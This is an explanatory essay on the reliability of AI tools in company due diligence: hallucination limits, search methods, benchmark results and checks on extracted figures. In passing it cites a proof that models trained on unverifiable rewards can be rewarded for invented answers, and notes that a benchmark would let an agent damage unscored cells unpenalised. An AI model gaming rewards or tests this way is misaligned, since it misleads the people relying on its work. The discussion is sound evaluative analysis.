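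*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a different criticism of the diagonal argument, which is that an infinite number of failures can still be very rare. Suppose a user picks question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that fails on every question after the 20th fails on infinitely many, but the user will pick one of those only about once in a million attempts.

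Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data of the kind users will ask about, a program can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes. The program in the proof memorises every short question and returns a blank for the rest. By their formula, covering questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet would take more than 10^30 examples. They acknowledge that this is a huge amount of data and don't recommend the method. They argue that errors in real models come from the data and the algorithms, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain them. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how low the hallucination rate of a practical system can go.

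### What the theorems of 2026 add

Imamura examines how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong if it may abstain. In some areas of mathematics, no program can say "yes" to every statement that the axioms prove and "no" to every statement that they refute, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have definite answers. This limit does not apply where an algorithm can settle every question, such as whether a figure appears in a finite set of files. Imamura notes that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real systems err.

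A vendor that promises "zero" hallucinations could mean that the rate approaches zero or that hallucinations stop entirely. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract program that sees examples of a language and must produce new valid sentences. For some collections of languages, a program can make its hallucination rate approach zero, but no program can guarantee that hallucinations ever stop. If a program erred on its 10th, 100th and 1,000th outputs, and so on, its error rate would approach zero but the errors would never end.

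Limited memory also limits how reliable a model can be. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that stores a set of random facts and later judges whether a statement is one of them. They assume perfect training data and let the model reject anything it hasn't stored. If the model must recognise every fact, and false statements vastly outnumber facts, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact to accept only a share ε of the false statements. With ten bits per fact, it accepts at least one in 1,024 false statements, and with five bits, at least one in 32. If there are 100 plausible wrong figures for Calder's loans, a model with five bits per fact would accept about three of them on average.

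Guo and Li also show that when a model with limited memory reports probabilities, it makes the best use of that memory by being highly confident about all the true statements and equally confident about some false ones. This works better than forgetting some facts or being unsure of everything. Small models that they trained on random strings behaved this way, as did larger models that they trained further on artificial ID numbers and real ISBNs (book identification numbers). In this setting, neither a confident tone nor a high probability can distinguish the true figure from the false ones.

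*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) proves a similar bound, in which learning general rules leaves less of a fixed information budget for telling facts from falsehoods. Both papers suggest keeping the facts in documents outside the model.

### With the documents open

A diligence tool has access to the data room, so it doesn't need to rely on its training data for facts about Calder's loans. Kalai and Vempala distinguish this situation from the one in their theorem, and see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a source document it has been given. If software can check claims against the document perfectly, it can remove every claim that fails, so the theory allows an error rate of zero for those claims.

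Giving current models the documents doesn't reduce hallucinations to zero, however. If a search finds nothing, a model whose training rewarded guessing may guess. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes one form of this, "parametric leakage", in which the model answers from its training when the documents don't contain the answer. Tests based on well-known public facts tend to miss the problem because the leaked answer is often right, whereas for a company like Calder it would usually be wrong.

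A model that reads documents well can also fail to notice when information is missing. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, scored 88.3% for grounding its answers in a large set of documents, but when asked about people or things that did not exist, it made up information 30.4% of the time.

Training could reduce such guesses, but only if the trainer can tell a supported answer from an invented one. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if checking an answer takes more work than the trainer can do, no method of training on the trainer's rewards can guarantee honest answers, even when the model has the relevant documents. An invented answer then earns the same reward as a true one. A trainer can quickly check a loan balance against the balance sheet, but to check a statement that none of Calder's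 300 contracts lets a customer leave after a change of owner, someone has to read all 300.

Software that checks claims against the files could block the misread loan balance and the invented study in Calder's draft. It could mark Ellerby's renewal as an open question but couldn't answer it. The figure from the superseded accounts would pass unless the software also checked which version was current. A filter that only removes statements couldn't add the missing clause.

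## Finding all the evidence in the data room

The clause that lets Ellerby leave if Calder changes owner will reach the report only if the software turns the contract into text, recognises it as relevant and gives the right page to the model. Suppose that Calder's data room holds 3,000 documents totalling 30,000 pages, and that 300 of the documents are contracts.

### Reading scans and splitting documents

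Many older contracts exist only as scans, which are pictures of pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into letters, and layout analysis works out which letters belong to which paragraph, column or table cell. The legal prototype that Hübers and colleagues built does both, and separately labels files that it can't read or that copy protection blocks. Without that label, a file that failed to open would look the same in a search as a file with nothing relevant in it.

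OCR can miss a faint decimal point and turn £9.4 million into £94 million. Layout analysis can shift a column and put a 2024 figure under 2025. Later steps then work from the wrong text, and nobody will notice unless they check the page image. Hübers and colleagues measured how well their software sorts documents and answers questions, but not how often it misreads a scan. A buyer could estimate that rate by comparing a random sample of figures with the page images. By the rule of three, 300 figures without a mistake would put the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

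The software then cuts the text into passages, since a whole contract covers too many subjects for a search to match it well to one question. A cut in the wrong place can separate a table from its heading. That could explain why Calder's capital spending, which was stated in thousands, appeared as £1,850. To prevent this, developers can keep tables whole, repeat the headings in each part of a long table, and label every passage with its file, date and section.

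*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test based on US company filings, splits each filing at the section headings that the regulator prescribes. Data rooms have no such standard headings. Hübers and colleagues instead cut long documents into overlapping stretches of several pages, so a clause that runs over a page break should appear whole in at least one of them. They then call the model again to combine the answers from the different stretches.

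### Keyword search, vector search and reranking

Keyword search looks for the words of the question and gives more weight to rare ones. In the most common method, BM25, the weight of a word is roughly

ln(N/n)

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. If Calder's data room yields 12,000 passages, of which 40 mention Ellerby and 6,000 contain "contract", the weights are 5.7 and 0.7. BM25 adds up the weights of the matching words, gives less credit for each repetition and adjusts for the length of the passage.

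This works well for names, years and accounting terms but fails when the document uses different words. The Ellerby contract might say that the customer may leave if anyone acquires more than half of the supplier's voting shares, without ever mentioning a "change of control".

Vector search can find that clause. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and it is trained so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the question and returns the passages with the closest lists. But Calder's accounts for 2024 and 2025 discuss the same things in nearly the same words, so their lists will be almost identical, and the search may return a passage from the wrong year.

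Reranking adds a second stage to the search. A slower model reads the question alongside each passage on the first search's shortlist and reorders the list. It can't recover a passage that the first search left off.

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on 15,311 passages from the filings of 43 companies. For 2,500 questions that each depended on one passage, they recorded how often the search found it:

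| Method | Right passage came first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 17% | 41% |
| Keyword, reranked | 24% | 45% |
| Vector | 7% | 27% |
| Vector, reranked | 22% | 36% |
| Both combined | 5% | 17% |
| Both combined, reranked | 14% | 22% |

Combining the two searches, as engineers often recommend, did worse here than using either alone. The two methods returned almost entirely different passages, and averaging their scores pushed good results from each down the list. Vector search was better for questions that compared companies. It found evidence on more than one company in 24% of cases, against 10% for keyword search.

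These are poor results, partly because Jiang and colleagues used small, free embedding models. Newer ones would probably do better, but the test still shows that a buyer can't assume a standard search will find the right page.

Similar wording also doesn't show that a passage is still valid. In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers marketed retrieval as a solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. One answer presented an overturned ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

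Those products are now old, but the cause Magesh and colleagues identified applies to any search by similarity, which can't distinguish a text in force from a similar one that isn't. Calder's two versions of the 2025 management accounts pose the same problem. The software needs each file's date and status as well as its contents.

### Search errors and reading errors

An answer can be wrong because the search missed the evidence or because the model misread it. Jiang and colleagues separated these causes by giving models the right passages in one test and the top five search results in another. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, using the best search method for each type of question.

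| Type of question | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details in one document | 92% | 43% | 26% |
| Comparing companies | 83% | 44% | 11% |
| Following one company over several years | 86% | 44% | 19% |

The last column comes from a smaller sample of questions. For the second and third rows, that sample excluded the questions that needed the most passages, so the true loss from searching may be larger. For 75% of the comparison questions, the search returned none of the right passages. On questions about several years, it sometimes found the right passage but ranked it below or among similar ones from other years.

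In every row, the gap between the experts and GPT-5 with the right passages is larger than the further loss when GPT-5 has to search for them. These figures support a weaker claim than Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck. However, the marking was strict. When GPT-5 had the right passages for questions about one document, 41% of its answers were correct but incomplete, and 15% contained factual errors.

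The reading errors included confusing two companies and inventing trends. In one case, a model found the correct percentages for two years, 70% and 65%, but swapped them, which a better search wouldn't have prevented.

### When an agent does the searching

An agent can search more than once. It can look for an exact phrase, notice that a file refers to another document, and then find that document. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) measured how well this works. Sánchez built an artificial data room of company filings, credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates, and wrote 41 questions about it. Six models answered each question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the full room.

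| Model | Accuracy, relevant files only | Accuracy, full room | Cost per correct answer, relevant files only | Cost per correct answer, full room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 81% | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% | 79% | $0.06 | $0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 78% | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 74% | $0.17 | $0.78 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 83% | 74% | $0.40 | $0.61 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85% | 68% | $0.18 | $1.20 |

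All six models did worse in the full data room. They also used tools between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often, and for five of the six, a correct answer cost about five to seven times as much.

Claude Fable 5 ran out of search budget on 55% of its attempts in the full room and then had to answer with what it had found. It got 72% of those right, compared with 87% when it stopped searching by itself. A larger budget might have helped, although the questions that used up the budget were probably also harder.

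Accuracy fell as questions required longer chains of look-ups. To decide whether a fund may buy more of an investment, for example, an agent has to find the version of the fund's mandate that was in force on the day, the limit in that version, and the fund's value in a month-end report. None of the three documents mentions the others. Calder's buyer faces a similar chain when it asks how much revenue could leave after the sale. The agent must find every contract with a change-of-control clause, match the names in the contracts to customers in the ledger and look up the revenue from each. These are the averages across Sánchez's six models:

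| Look-ups | Questions | Relevant files only | Full room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 3 | 9 | 92% | 80% |
| 4 | 17 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 57% |

If each look-up had the same independent chance of failing, 97% accuracy with two look-ups would imply about 93% with five. Actual accuracy with five was only 57%, so the longer questions must have been harder in other ways too. These questions were hard even without the irrelevant files, so better searching would solve only part of the problem. The look-up counts are Sánchez's own labels, and some questions may need fewer look-ups than their labels indicate.

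He documents weaknesses in his marking. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the expected text or a number close enough to the expected one. The program could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million", and it rejected some dates and company names written in a different form. Accepting such equivalents would change 46 of the 1,468 marks, all from wrong to right.

When Sánchez reviewed answers and disputed questions by hand, he found that two of the 41 questions were defective when checked against their source documents. Answers to a third were graded on a detail that the question didn't ask for. Three of the models included it anyway and got some credit, while the other three scored zero.

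Without the two defective questions, the fall in accuracy is statistically clear for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The differences between models are mostly within the margin of error, so the table is no guide to which one to buy. The results still suggest that a vendor who tests a tool on hand-picked files will overstate how well it works in a real data room. They don't show whether the agents failed to find the evidence or found it and misused it, though *DeepFinance* (2026) reports that leading models often find evidence that matters to a deal and fail to act on it.

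### Reading every document

Instead of searching, software can have a model read all 3,000 documents. An early comparison is *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 150 questions about US company filings and checked every answer by hand. When GPT-4-Turbo worked from search results, it answered 29 questions correctly (19%), answered 20 incorrectly and gave no answer to the rest, according to Fortune (2023). With almost the whole filing in its prompt, it answered 79% correctly, The Decoder reported.

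Part of that gap may have come from giving the model the right filing, whereas a buyer's software has to find the relevant files among 3,000. Even so, the result suggests that a poor search can miss evidence that a model would have used correctly.

Islam and colleagues considered it unrealistic for businesses to have models read filings in full, because it was slow and the longest filings didn't fit in a prompt. Software can now split long documents and read the parts in parallel, as Hübers and colleagues do, and the cost is low. Calder's 30,000 pages come to perhaps 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives figures in its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* that imply a cost of about $9 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 in this kind of work, and about $0.21 for a small model, Inkling 2 Small. At those rates, one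 pass through the data room costs about $190 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $4 with Inkling 2 Small.

Searching is still cheaper for a single question. Sánchez's agents cost between $0.29 and $0.81 per question in the full room. But a model that reads every document can work on many questions in one pass. With 50 questions, the more expensive model would cost about $3.80 per question, plus the cost of writing the answers. For a company worth about £45 million, the difference is too small to justify missing a contract.

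In outline, the prototype from Hübers and colleagues sorts each document by type, then asks a set list of questions for that type, such as which country's law governs a contract. The model must answer every question or report that the document doesn't contain the information. An expert checked 41 answers and found them all correct, although that is a small sample.

Full reading can also miss evidence, because in this design a document that the software files under the wrong type gets the wrong questions. Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on two real data rooms with 149 documents between them. The best model, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on, ranked the correct type first for 98% of documents in one room and 95% in the other. With reasoning off, the figures were 84% and 90%. At a 5% error rate, 15 of Calder's 300 contracts would get the wrong questions unless a lawyer noticed. Lawyers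 do review the sorting, but the software directs their attention to the documents it is unsure about. To be safe, the buyer could run the few questions whose answers could stop the deal on every document, whatever its type.

A model that reads one document at a time also misses facts that depend on two. An amendment from 2024 might delete the clause that lets Ellerby leave, and the original contract would not show the deletion. Hübers and colleagues plan to add a function to match amendments to contracts, but had not built it when they wrote.

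For Calder, the best approach is to use both methods. Full reading should answer the standard questions that apply to every document, and an agent should then follow references from one document to another.

### Progress on company filings

Scores on questions about filings have risen a lot since 2023. The software vendor Fintool scored 98% on FinanceBench, compared with 19% for GPT-4-Turbo with search, which suggests that the easier questions are now largely solved. Harder tests have replaced them, notably Vals AI's Finance Agent. Experts from banks, hedge funds and startups wrote the 537 questions in its first version, and a second expert checked each one, according to *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025). The models work as agents that can search the web and the US regulator's database of filings. OpenAI's o3 had the best early score, 48.3%, The Decoder reported.

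On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%. Vals AI has changed the test several times, so these two scores don't show a rise of 21 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* but only 51.51% in version 2, which had harder questions, stricter limits on rounding and a new marking scheme. Scores then rose in version 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, went from 58.59% to 67.85%.

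The headline score on version 2 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark is higher than the share of perfect answers because it averages partial credit. Three language models mark the answers against each question's list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or figures without which an answer is useless. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns credit for each check it passes. Vals AI gives the best model's share of perfect answers as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

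The best results in version 2 were for finding and summarising information, with a top score of 85% for analysing earnings. The top score fell to 52% for comparing the valuations of several companies, which requires figures from many documents, and to 35% for building financial models, which also depends on calculation.

Calder's data room would be harder to search than these filings in one respect, because a private seller can name and arrange its files however it likes, while listed companies file under standard headings in a public database.

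### Showing that something is absent

Suppose the report states that no contract except Ellerby's has a change-of-control clause. A citation can show the reader Ellerby's clause, but it can't show that the other contracts lack one. The best evidence for that is that a person or a program read every document and found no other such clause. A search that returns nothing is much weaker evidence, since a clause may use other words or be in a scan that the software misread.

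Lawyers face the same problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes the Legal Track, a research programme that tested search methods for discovery. The organisers prioritised recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) over precision (the share of its results that are relevant), because real requests often demand "all" the evidence on a subject. They couldn't review every document that the searches had rejected, so they checked a sample.

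Calder's buyer can do the same. The software identifies 300 documents as contracts, and reviewers read them all and find only Ellerby's clause. The other 2,700 documents form the discard pile, which could still contain such a clause in a side letter filed as correspondence or a purchase order with contract terms on the back. The reviewers read 300 of these documents, chosen at random, and find none.

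If K documents in the pile contain a clause, the chance that the sample misses them all is about

(1 − 300/2,700)^K

This falls below 5% when K reaches 26. The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the pile hides no more than 25 clauses, which is little comfort when a single clause could cost Calder a major customer. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Documents sampled from 2,700 | Clauses that could remain hidden (95% confidence) |
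|---|---|
| 300 | Up to 25 |
| 900 | Up to 7 |
| 1,350 | Up to 4 |
| 2,565 | None |

The reviewers must read 95% of the pile to have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden clause. Sampling is therefore good for detecting that the sorting has failed badly, but it can't establish that the pile contains no such clause. For a clause that could stop the deal, the software should read all 2,700 documents, which costs less than $200 at the rates above.

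Sampling gives equally rough answers when the buyer wants a complete list. Suppose the 300 contracts had contained 12 change-of-control clauses, and the sample from the pile had turned up one more. One clause in a sample of 300 suggests about nine in the whole pile, so the first search would have found 12 of about 21 clauses, a recall of 57%. But finding one clause in the sample is consistent with anything from one to about 47 in the pile, so recall could be anywhere from 20% to 92%.

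Discovery lawyers have often overlooked this. Some early reviews estimated elusion, the share of relevant documents among those that nobody had reviewed. A sample of 2,399 documents measures that share to within two percentage points, which is 54 documents in Calder's pile. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 that followed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even samples of 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall. Samples of that size can expose a major failure but can't guarantee that a review succeeded.

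Software that reads every document can still miss clauses it fails to recognise. The buyer can test for this with contracts from earlier deals in which lawyers have already marked the change-of-control clauses. If the software finds all 60 clauses in such a set, then by the rule of three the buyer can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, provided that Calder's contracts are similar to those in the test.

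The report should then state what the software read: "The software read all 3,000 documents in the data room on 3 March, except 14 that it could not open, and found one change-of-control clause, in the Ellerby contract." A reader can check that sentence against a log of the files and ask the seller for readable copies of the 14.

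## Extracting figures and calculating with them

After finding the right page, the software has to copy the figure into the analysis. A language model that does this by writing the number out can change it, for example from £9.4 million of bank loans to £4.9 million. It is safer to have the model locate the figure and ordinary code copy it and do the arithmetic.

### Storing a figure with its labels

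The number 30,250 is of no use until the software knows what it measures, in what unit and for which year. Structured extraction stores each of these details in its own field. Here are two records from Calder's audited accounts:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Revenue | Gross profit |
| Value as printed | 30,250 | 10,831 |
| Unit | £ thousand | £ thousand |
| Period | Year to 31 December 2025 | Year to 31 December 2025 |
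| Entity | Calder Pumps | Calder Pumps |
| Location | 2025 accounts, page 14, row 1, column 1 | 2025 accounts, page 14, row 3, column 1 |

The model chooses the cell and code copies the characters from it, so the model can't swap digits. A weaker design lets the model type the value and then checks that the value appears somewhere on the page. The 2024 figure would also pass that check, because it is in the next column.

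Code can also compare the fields. Before dividing gross profit by revenue, a program can convert both to pounds and stop unless the periods and entities match. If it then copies the period from the inputs to the result, it won't label the 2024 margin as 2025.

Filling in the fields correctly is harder than copying digits. The unit may be in a heading on an earlier page, as it was for Calder's capital spending. Accounts often show a parent company and its whole group in adjacent columns. In a German balance sheet, 9,400 appears as 9.400, which a program set up for English would read as 9.4. If the model gets one of these fields wrong, the code will copy the digits exactly but attach the wrong meaning to them.

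### Figures that are already labelled

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to tag their financial statements in XBRL, a machine-readable format. Each tag gives the accounting item, company, period, unit and precision. In the inline version, the tags are embedded in the page that people read. A table might show 1,850 with a tag that scales it by a thousand, so software reads the value as 1,850,000.

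Tags remove most of the guesswork, but companies choose the tags, sometimes badly. They can also create their own tags for items missing from the standard list, which makes companies harder to compare. EBITDA usually has no tag because accounting standards don't define it, so software has to calculate it from tagged components.

Most documents in a private company's data room have no tags. British companies generally send tagged accounts to the tax authority, so Calder's buyer could ask for that file. For the management accounts, the best substitute is an export from the bookkeeping system, which gives the software rows and columns to read instead of a picture of a page.

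Even an official source may supply figures only inside documents. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system for a Greek investment fund. The system downloads companies' accounts as PDFs from the national business registry. Software turns the pages into text, and a language model condenses the text into a few items, such as revenue, total assets and operating profit, each with a file and page number. If a figure is in neither the registry nor commercial databases, the report prints "Not Found" in its place.

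This makes gaps easy to see and gives readers a page to check. But a language model still writes out the figures, and Alexandrou and Pramatari don't report how often those figures match the filings. They also acknowledge that two runs on the same inputs can produce different text, and that they haven't measured how much it differs.

### How LEXI labels its answers

The legal prototype that Hübers and colleagues built, called LEXI, applies the same idea to contracts and other legal documents. For each question about a document, the model returns an answer, an explanation, and one or more word-for-word snippets with page numbers. It also has to give the answer one of three labels:

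- "exact" if it copied the answer from the document;
- "inferred" if it had to deduce or reformat the answer;
- "not_found" if the document doesn't contain the information.

If the Ellerby contract stated that it lasts two years from 1 January 2026, an end date of 31 December 2027 would be labelled "inferred". From the label, the lawyer would know that the date appears nowhere in the contract and that someone should check the deduction. The AI should return "not_found" when asked whether Ellerby plans to renew.

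A program then looks for each snippet in the text that the software extracted from the document. If it finds the snippet, the lawyer sees the passage highlighted on the original page. If it doesn't, the answer still appears but without a highlight, so the lawyer has to notice that the highlight is missing.

Matching snippets catches invented quotations and takes very little computation. It can't show that a real quotation supports the answer, because the model might quote a notice period and leave out the exception in the next sentence. It also compares the snippet with the extracted text, not the scan. If the software misread £9.4 million as £94 million, the wrong figure would still match, although a lawyer looking at the highlighted page could see the mistake.

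Lawyers review LEXI's work twice before it drafts the report. They confirm each file's type, then correct the answers, add comments and rate the risks. Only these reviewed findings go to the drafting model. The model is instructed not to change a lawyer's risk rating and to leave a topic empty if the lawyers approved nothing relevant. An instruction is weaker than a rule in code, so the model could still distort a finding as it rewrites it, and the lawyers also edit the draft.

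The evidence that LEXI works is thin. The expert found all 41 answers correct, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of 7%, and the answers came from only two models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. The expert compared the answers with reference answers but did not check the snippets, so the test doesn't show how often LEXI cites the right passage. Citation accuracy can't be inferred from answer quality. Hübers and colleagues mention an experiment on regulatory questions in which a model without documents scored nearly as well for answer quality as one with them, although it cited nothing and misstated legal obligations.

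They haven't formally evaluated the report drafting either. They want a larger study to test whether the drafts are complete and preserve the lawyers' assessments, and to measure how much editing the drafts need.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Once the figures are in records, the model can write a formula and have a program calculate the result. In a spreadsheet, the gross margin should be a formula that divides the gross profit cell by the revenue cell. A reader can click on it to see where the result came from, and it updates if either input changes. A typed-in 35.8%, which modellers call a hard-coded value, doesn't show how it was calculated or update when the inputs change.

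Tracelight (2026), which sells AI software for spreadsheets, ran its own test of 240 tasks in 80 real workbooks. Its agent scored 75%, against 68% for GPT-5.5. The test gives no credit for hard-coded results, even when the number is right. However, it scores only the cells that the agent was asked to fill, so an agent could damage the rest of the workbook without losing points. A buyer who lets an agent edit a financial model should therefore compare every cell before and after the edit.

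Code will also run a wrong calculation without raising an error. If the model writes a formula that adds back the insurance payout to Calder's EBITDA instead of deducting it, the program returns £6.6 million every time. For calculations that recur in every deal, a firm can avoid this by having people write and test the formulas once. The model then only has to choose a formula and supply the records.

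### One margin, three difficulties

Suppose the buyer wants to know how Calder's gross margin changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 accounts show both years. Calder began counting delivery costs as part of cost of sales in those accounts, and it restated 2024 on the same basis by moving £568,000 out of overheads. The original 2024 accounts are also in the data room.

| £ thousand | 2025 | 2024, restated | 2024, original |
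|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30,250 | 28,400 | 28,400 |
| Cost of sales | 19,420 | 17,608 | 17,040 |
| Gross profit | 10,831 | 10,792 | 11,360 |
| Gross margin | 35.8% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

The correct calculation for 2025 uses two cells:

10,831 ÷ 30,250 = 35.8%

Now suppose the agent takes gross profit from the management accounts, which are in pounds, and revenue from the audited accounts, which are in thousands. Without unit fields, it would calculate

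10,830,800 ÷ 30,250 = 35,804%

A rule that gross margins can't exceed 100% would catch this. A unit error that affects both cells is harder to spot. If the software misses the "£ thousand" heading, it will record revenue of £30,250 and gross profit of £10,831. The margin is still 35.8%, because the error cancels out, but every amount in the table is a thousand times too small.

The restatement is a problem when the agent compares the two years. If it takes the 2025 figures from the new accounts and the 2024 figures from the old ones, it will report that the margin fell by 4.2 percentage points. On a consistent basis, the margin fell by 2.2 points. Both sets of 2024 figures are genuine, and the arithmetic is right in both cases.

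Rounding makes correct figures look wrong. Subtracting cost of sales from revenue gives 10,830 (in £ thousands), but the 2025 accounts show 10,831 because Calder rounded each figure separately. A check that required an exact match would raise a false alarm here and in many other tables. Rounding three figures to the nearest £1,000 can create a total discrepancy of at most 3 × £500 = £1,500. Since the printed figures are whole thousands, the check should allow a difference of £1,000 and reject anything larger.

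A percentage tolerance is more dangerous, because a tolerance of 1% of gross profit would let through any error below about £108,000, including cost of sales misread as 19,480.

Ratios calculated from rounded figures also need a range. If a board paper gives revenue as £30.3 million and gross profit as £10.8 million, the margin is 35.6%, but the unrounded figures could produce anything from 35.4% to 35.9%. A margin within that range in the accounts would be consistent with the paper. The software should flag a margin outside it, such as 38%.

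### Which checks catch which errors

Many figures in a set of accounts must agree with one another, and a program can check them all in seconds. In the simplest case, the items in a table should add up to the subtotals below them.

The balance sheet has to satisfy an identity:

assets = liabilities + equity

Calder has assets of £23.5 million, liabilities of £14.5 million and equity of £9.0 million. If the software reads the bank loans as £4.9 million instead of £9.4 million, liabilities come to £10.0 million, and assets exceed liabilities plus equity by £4.5 million.

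A cash roll-forward starts with the cash at the beginning of the year, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The result should equal the cash at the end of the year. Calder started 2025 with £1.90 million, earned £4.65 million from operations, spent £1.85 million on equipment and paid £2.40 million to its lenders and owners:

1.90 + 4.65 − 1.85 − 2.40 = £2.30 million

The balance sheet also shows £2.30 million of cash. If the software had recorded capital spending as £1,850, the roll-forward would give £4.15 million and fail.

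The last check compares the same figure in different documents, such as revenue in the audited accounts, the management accounts and the tax return.

| Error | Subtotals | Balance sheet | Cash roll-forward | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit in pounds, revenue in thousands | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bank loans read as £4.9 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capital spending alone read as £1,850 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
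| Every figure in the file read in pounds, not thousands | No | No | No | Yes |
| Original 2024 margin compared with 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2025 EBITDA taken from superseded accounts | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three checks test whether the figures are consistent with each other, so they miss any error that leaves them consistent. A balance sheet still balances if every figure is divided by a thousand. The original 2024 accounts and the superseded 2025 accounts also balance, so these checks would miss figures taken from either by mistake.

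Comparing documents catches all six errors, but only if a second document contains the figure and the software recognises it as the same item. When the software finds two EBITDA figures for 2025, £6.3 million and £6.0 million, it can report the conflict but can't determine which is right. Matching figures can also both be wrong, because the board paper and the management accounts may contain the same mistake from one ledger. Many important facts, such as the notice period in a contract, aren't part of any sum.

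When a check fails, the size of the gap can help locate the error. IB-bench, a set of banking tasks for AI, includes a model of a buyout of Dave & Buster's, the American restaurant chain, in which one faulty row stops the balance sheet from balancing. The instructions suggest checking how the gap changes from year to year. A constant gap points to a typed-in number, and a growing one to a faulty link between formulas. It can also help to halve the gap and look for an item of that size, because adding an item that should have been subtracted creates a gap of twice its value. A gap divisible by nine may mean that two neighbouring digits were swapped, since such a swap always produces a multiple of nine, as with 9,400 and 4,900.

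These checks should run during extraction, before anything depends on the figures. Recalculating the numbers in a finished answer is a separate safeguard.

### Good formulas, wrong numbers

Tests show that AI-built spreadsheets can have correct formulas and still produce wrong results. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on building financial models like those junior bankers make, using source files and written instructions. Each of its 103 tasks would take an expert at least five hours. Vals AI keeps 51 of the tasks private and bases the published scores on those.

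Agents do each task twice. In one version they fill in an empty template, and a program compares the cells they filled in with an expert's model. In the other they build the workbook without a template, and a language model grades it against a checklist. Formula checks test whether cells refer to the right inputs, number checks test whether the values are correct, and presentation checks cover features such as colour-coding and source citations.

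Claude Opus 4.8, which led in July 2026, scored 87% on formula checks but only 61% on number checks. Newer models have narrowed the gap only slightly. These were the results on 20 October:

| Model | Formula checks | Number checks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 64% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90% | 65% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 62% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 60% | 71.7% |
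| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 69.4% |

Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if a value in one of those cells is wrong and the number check therefore fails. Errors also build up along a chain of formulas. If a result depended on four formulas, each with an independent 89% chance of being right, all four would be right 63% of the time. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from misread source figures and how much from mistakes earlier in the chain.

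The scores for different types of task support this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of data rooms, which cover topics such as customer concentration and margins. Mistakes in these summaries tend to affect only one part of the workbook. It scored 70% on buyout models and on discounted cash flow valuations, where nearly every figure feeds into the next. A buyer can therefore expect better results from AI when it tabulates Calder's sales by customer than when it forecasts the return on the deal.

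The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, which uses a newer model to mark the workbooks. As of 25 November, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 77.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 76.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 76.0%. Because the marker changed, these scores don't show whether models improved on October's results. All the overall scores include partial credit, and Vals AI warns that even a high score means "substantial but incomplete work" that isn't ready for a client.

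### Choosing the input

Exact arithmetic guarantees only that the result follows from the inputs. It doesn't help if the agent opens Calder's superseded accounts. Structured fields wouldn't prevent that error either, since the recorded unit, period, entity and page would all be correct for the superseded file.

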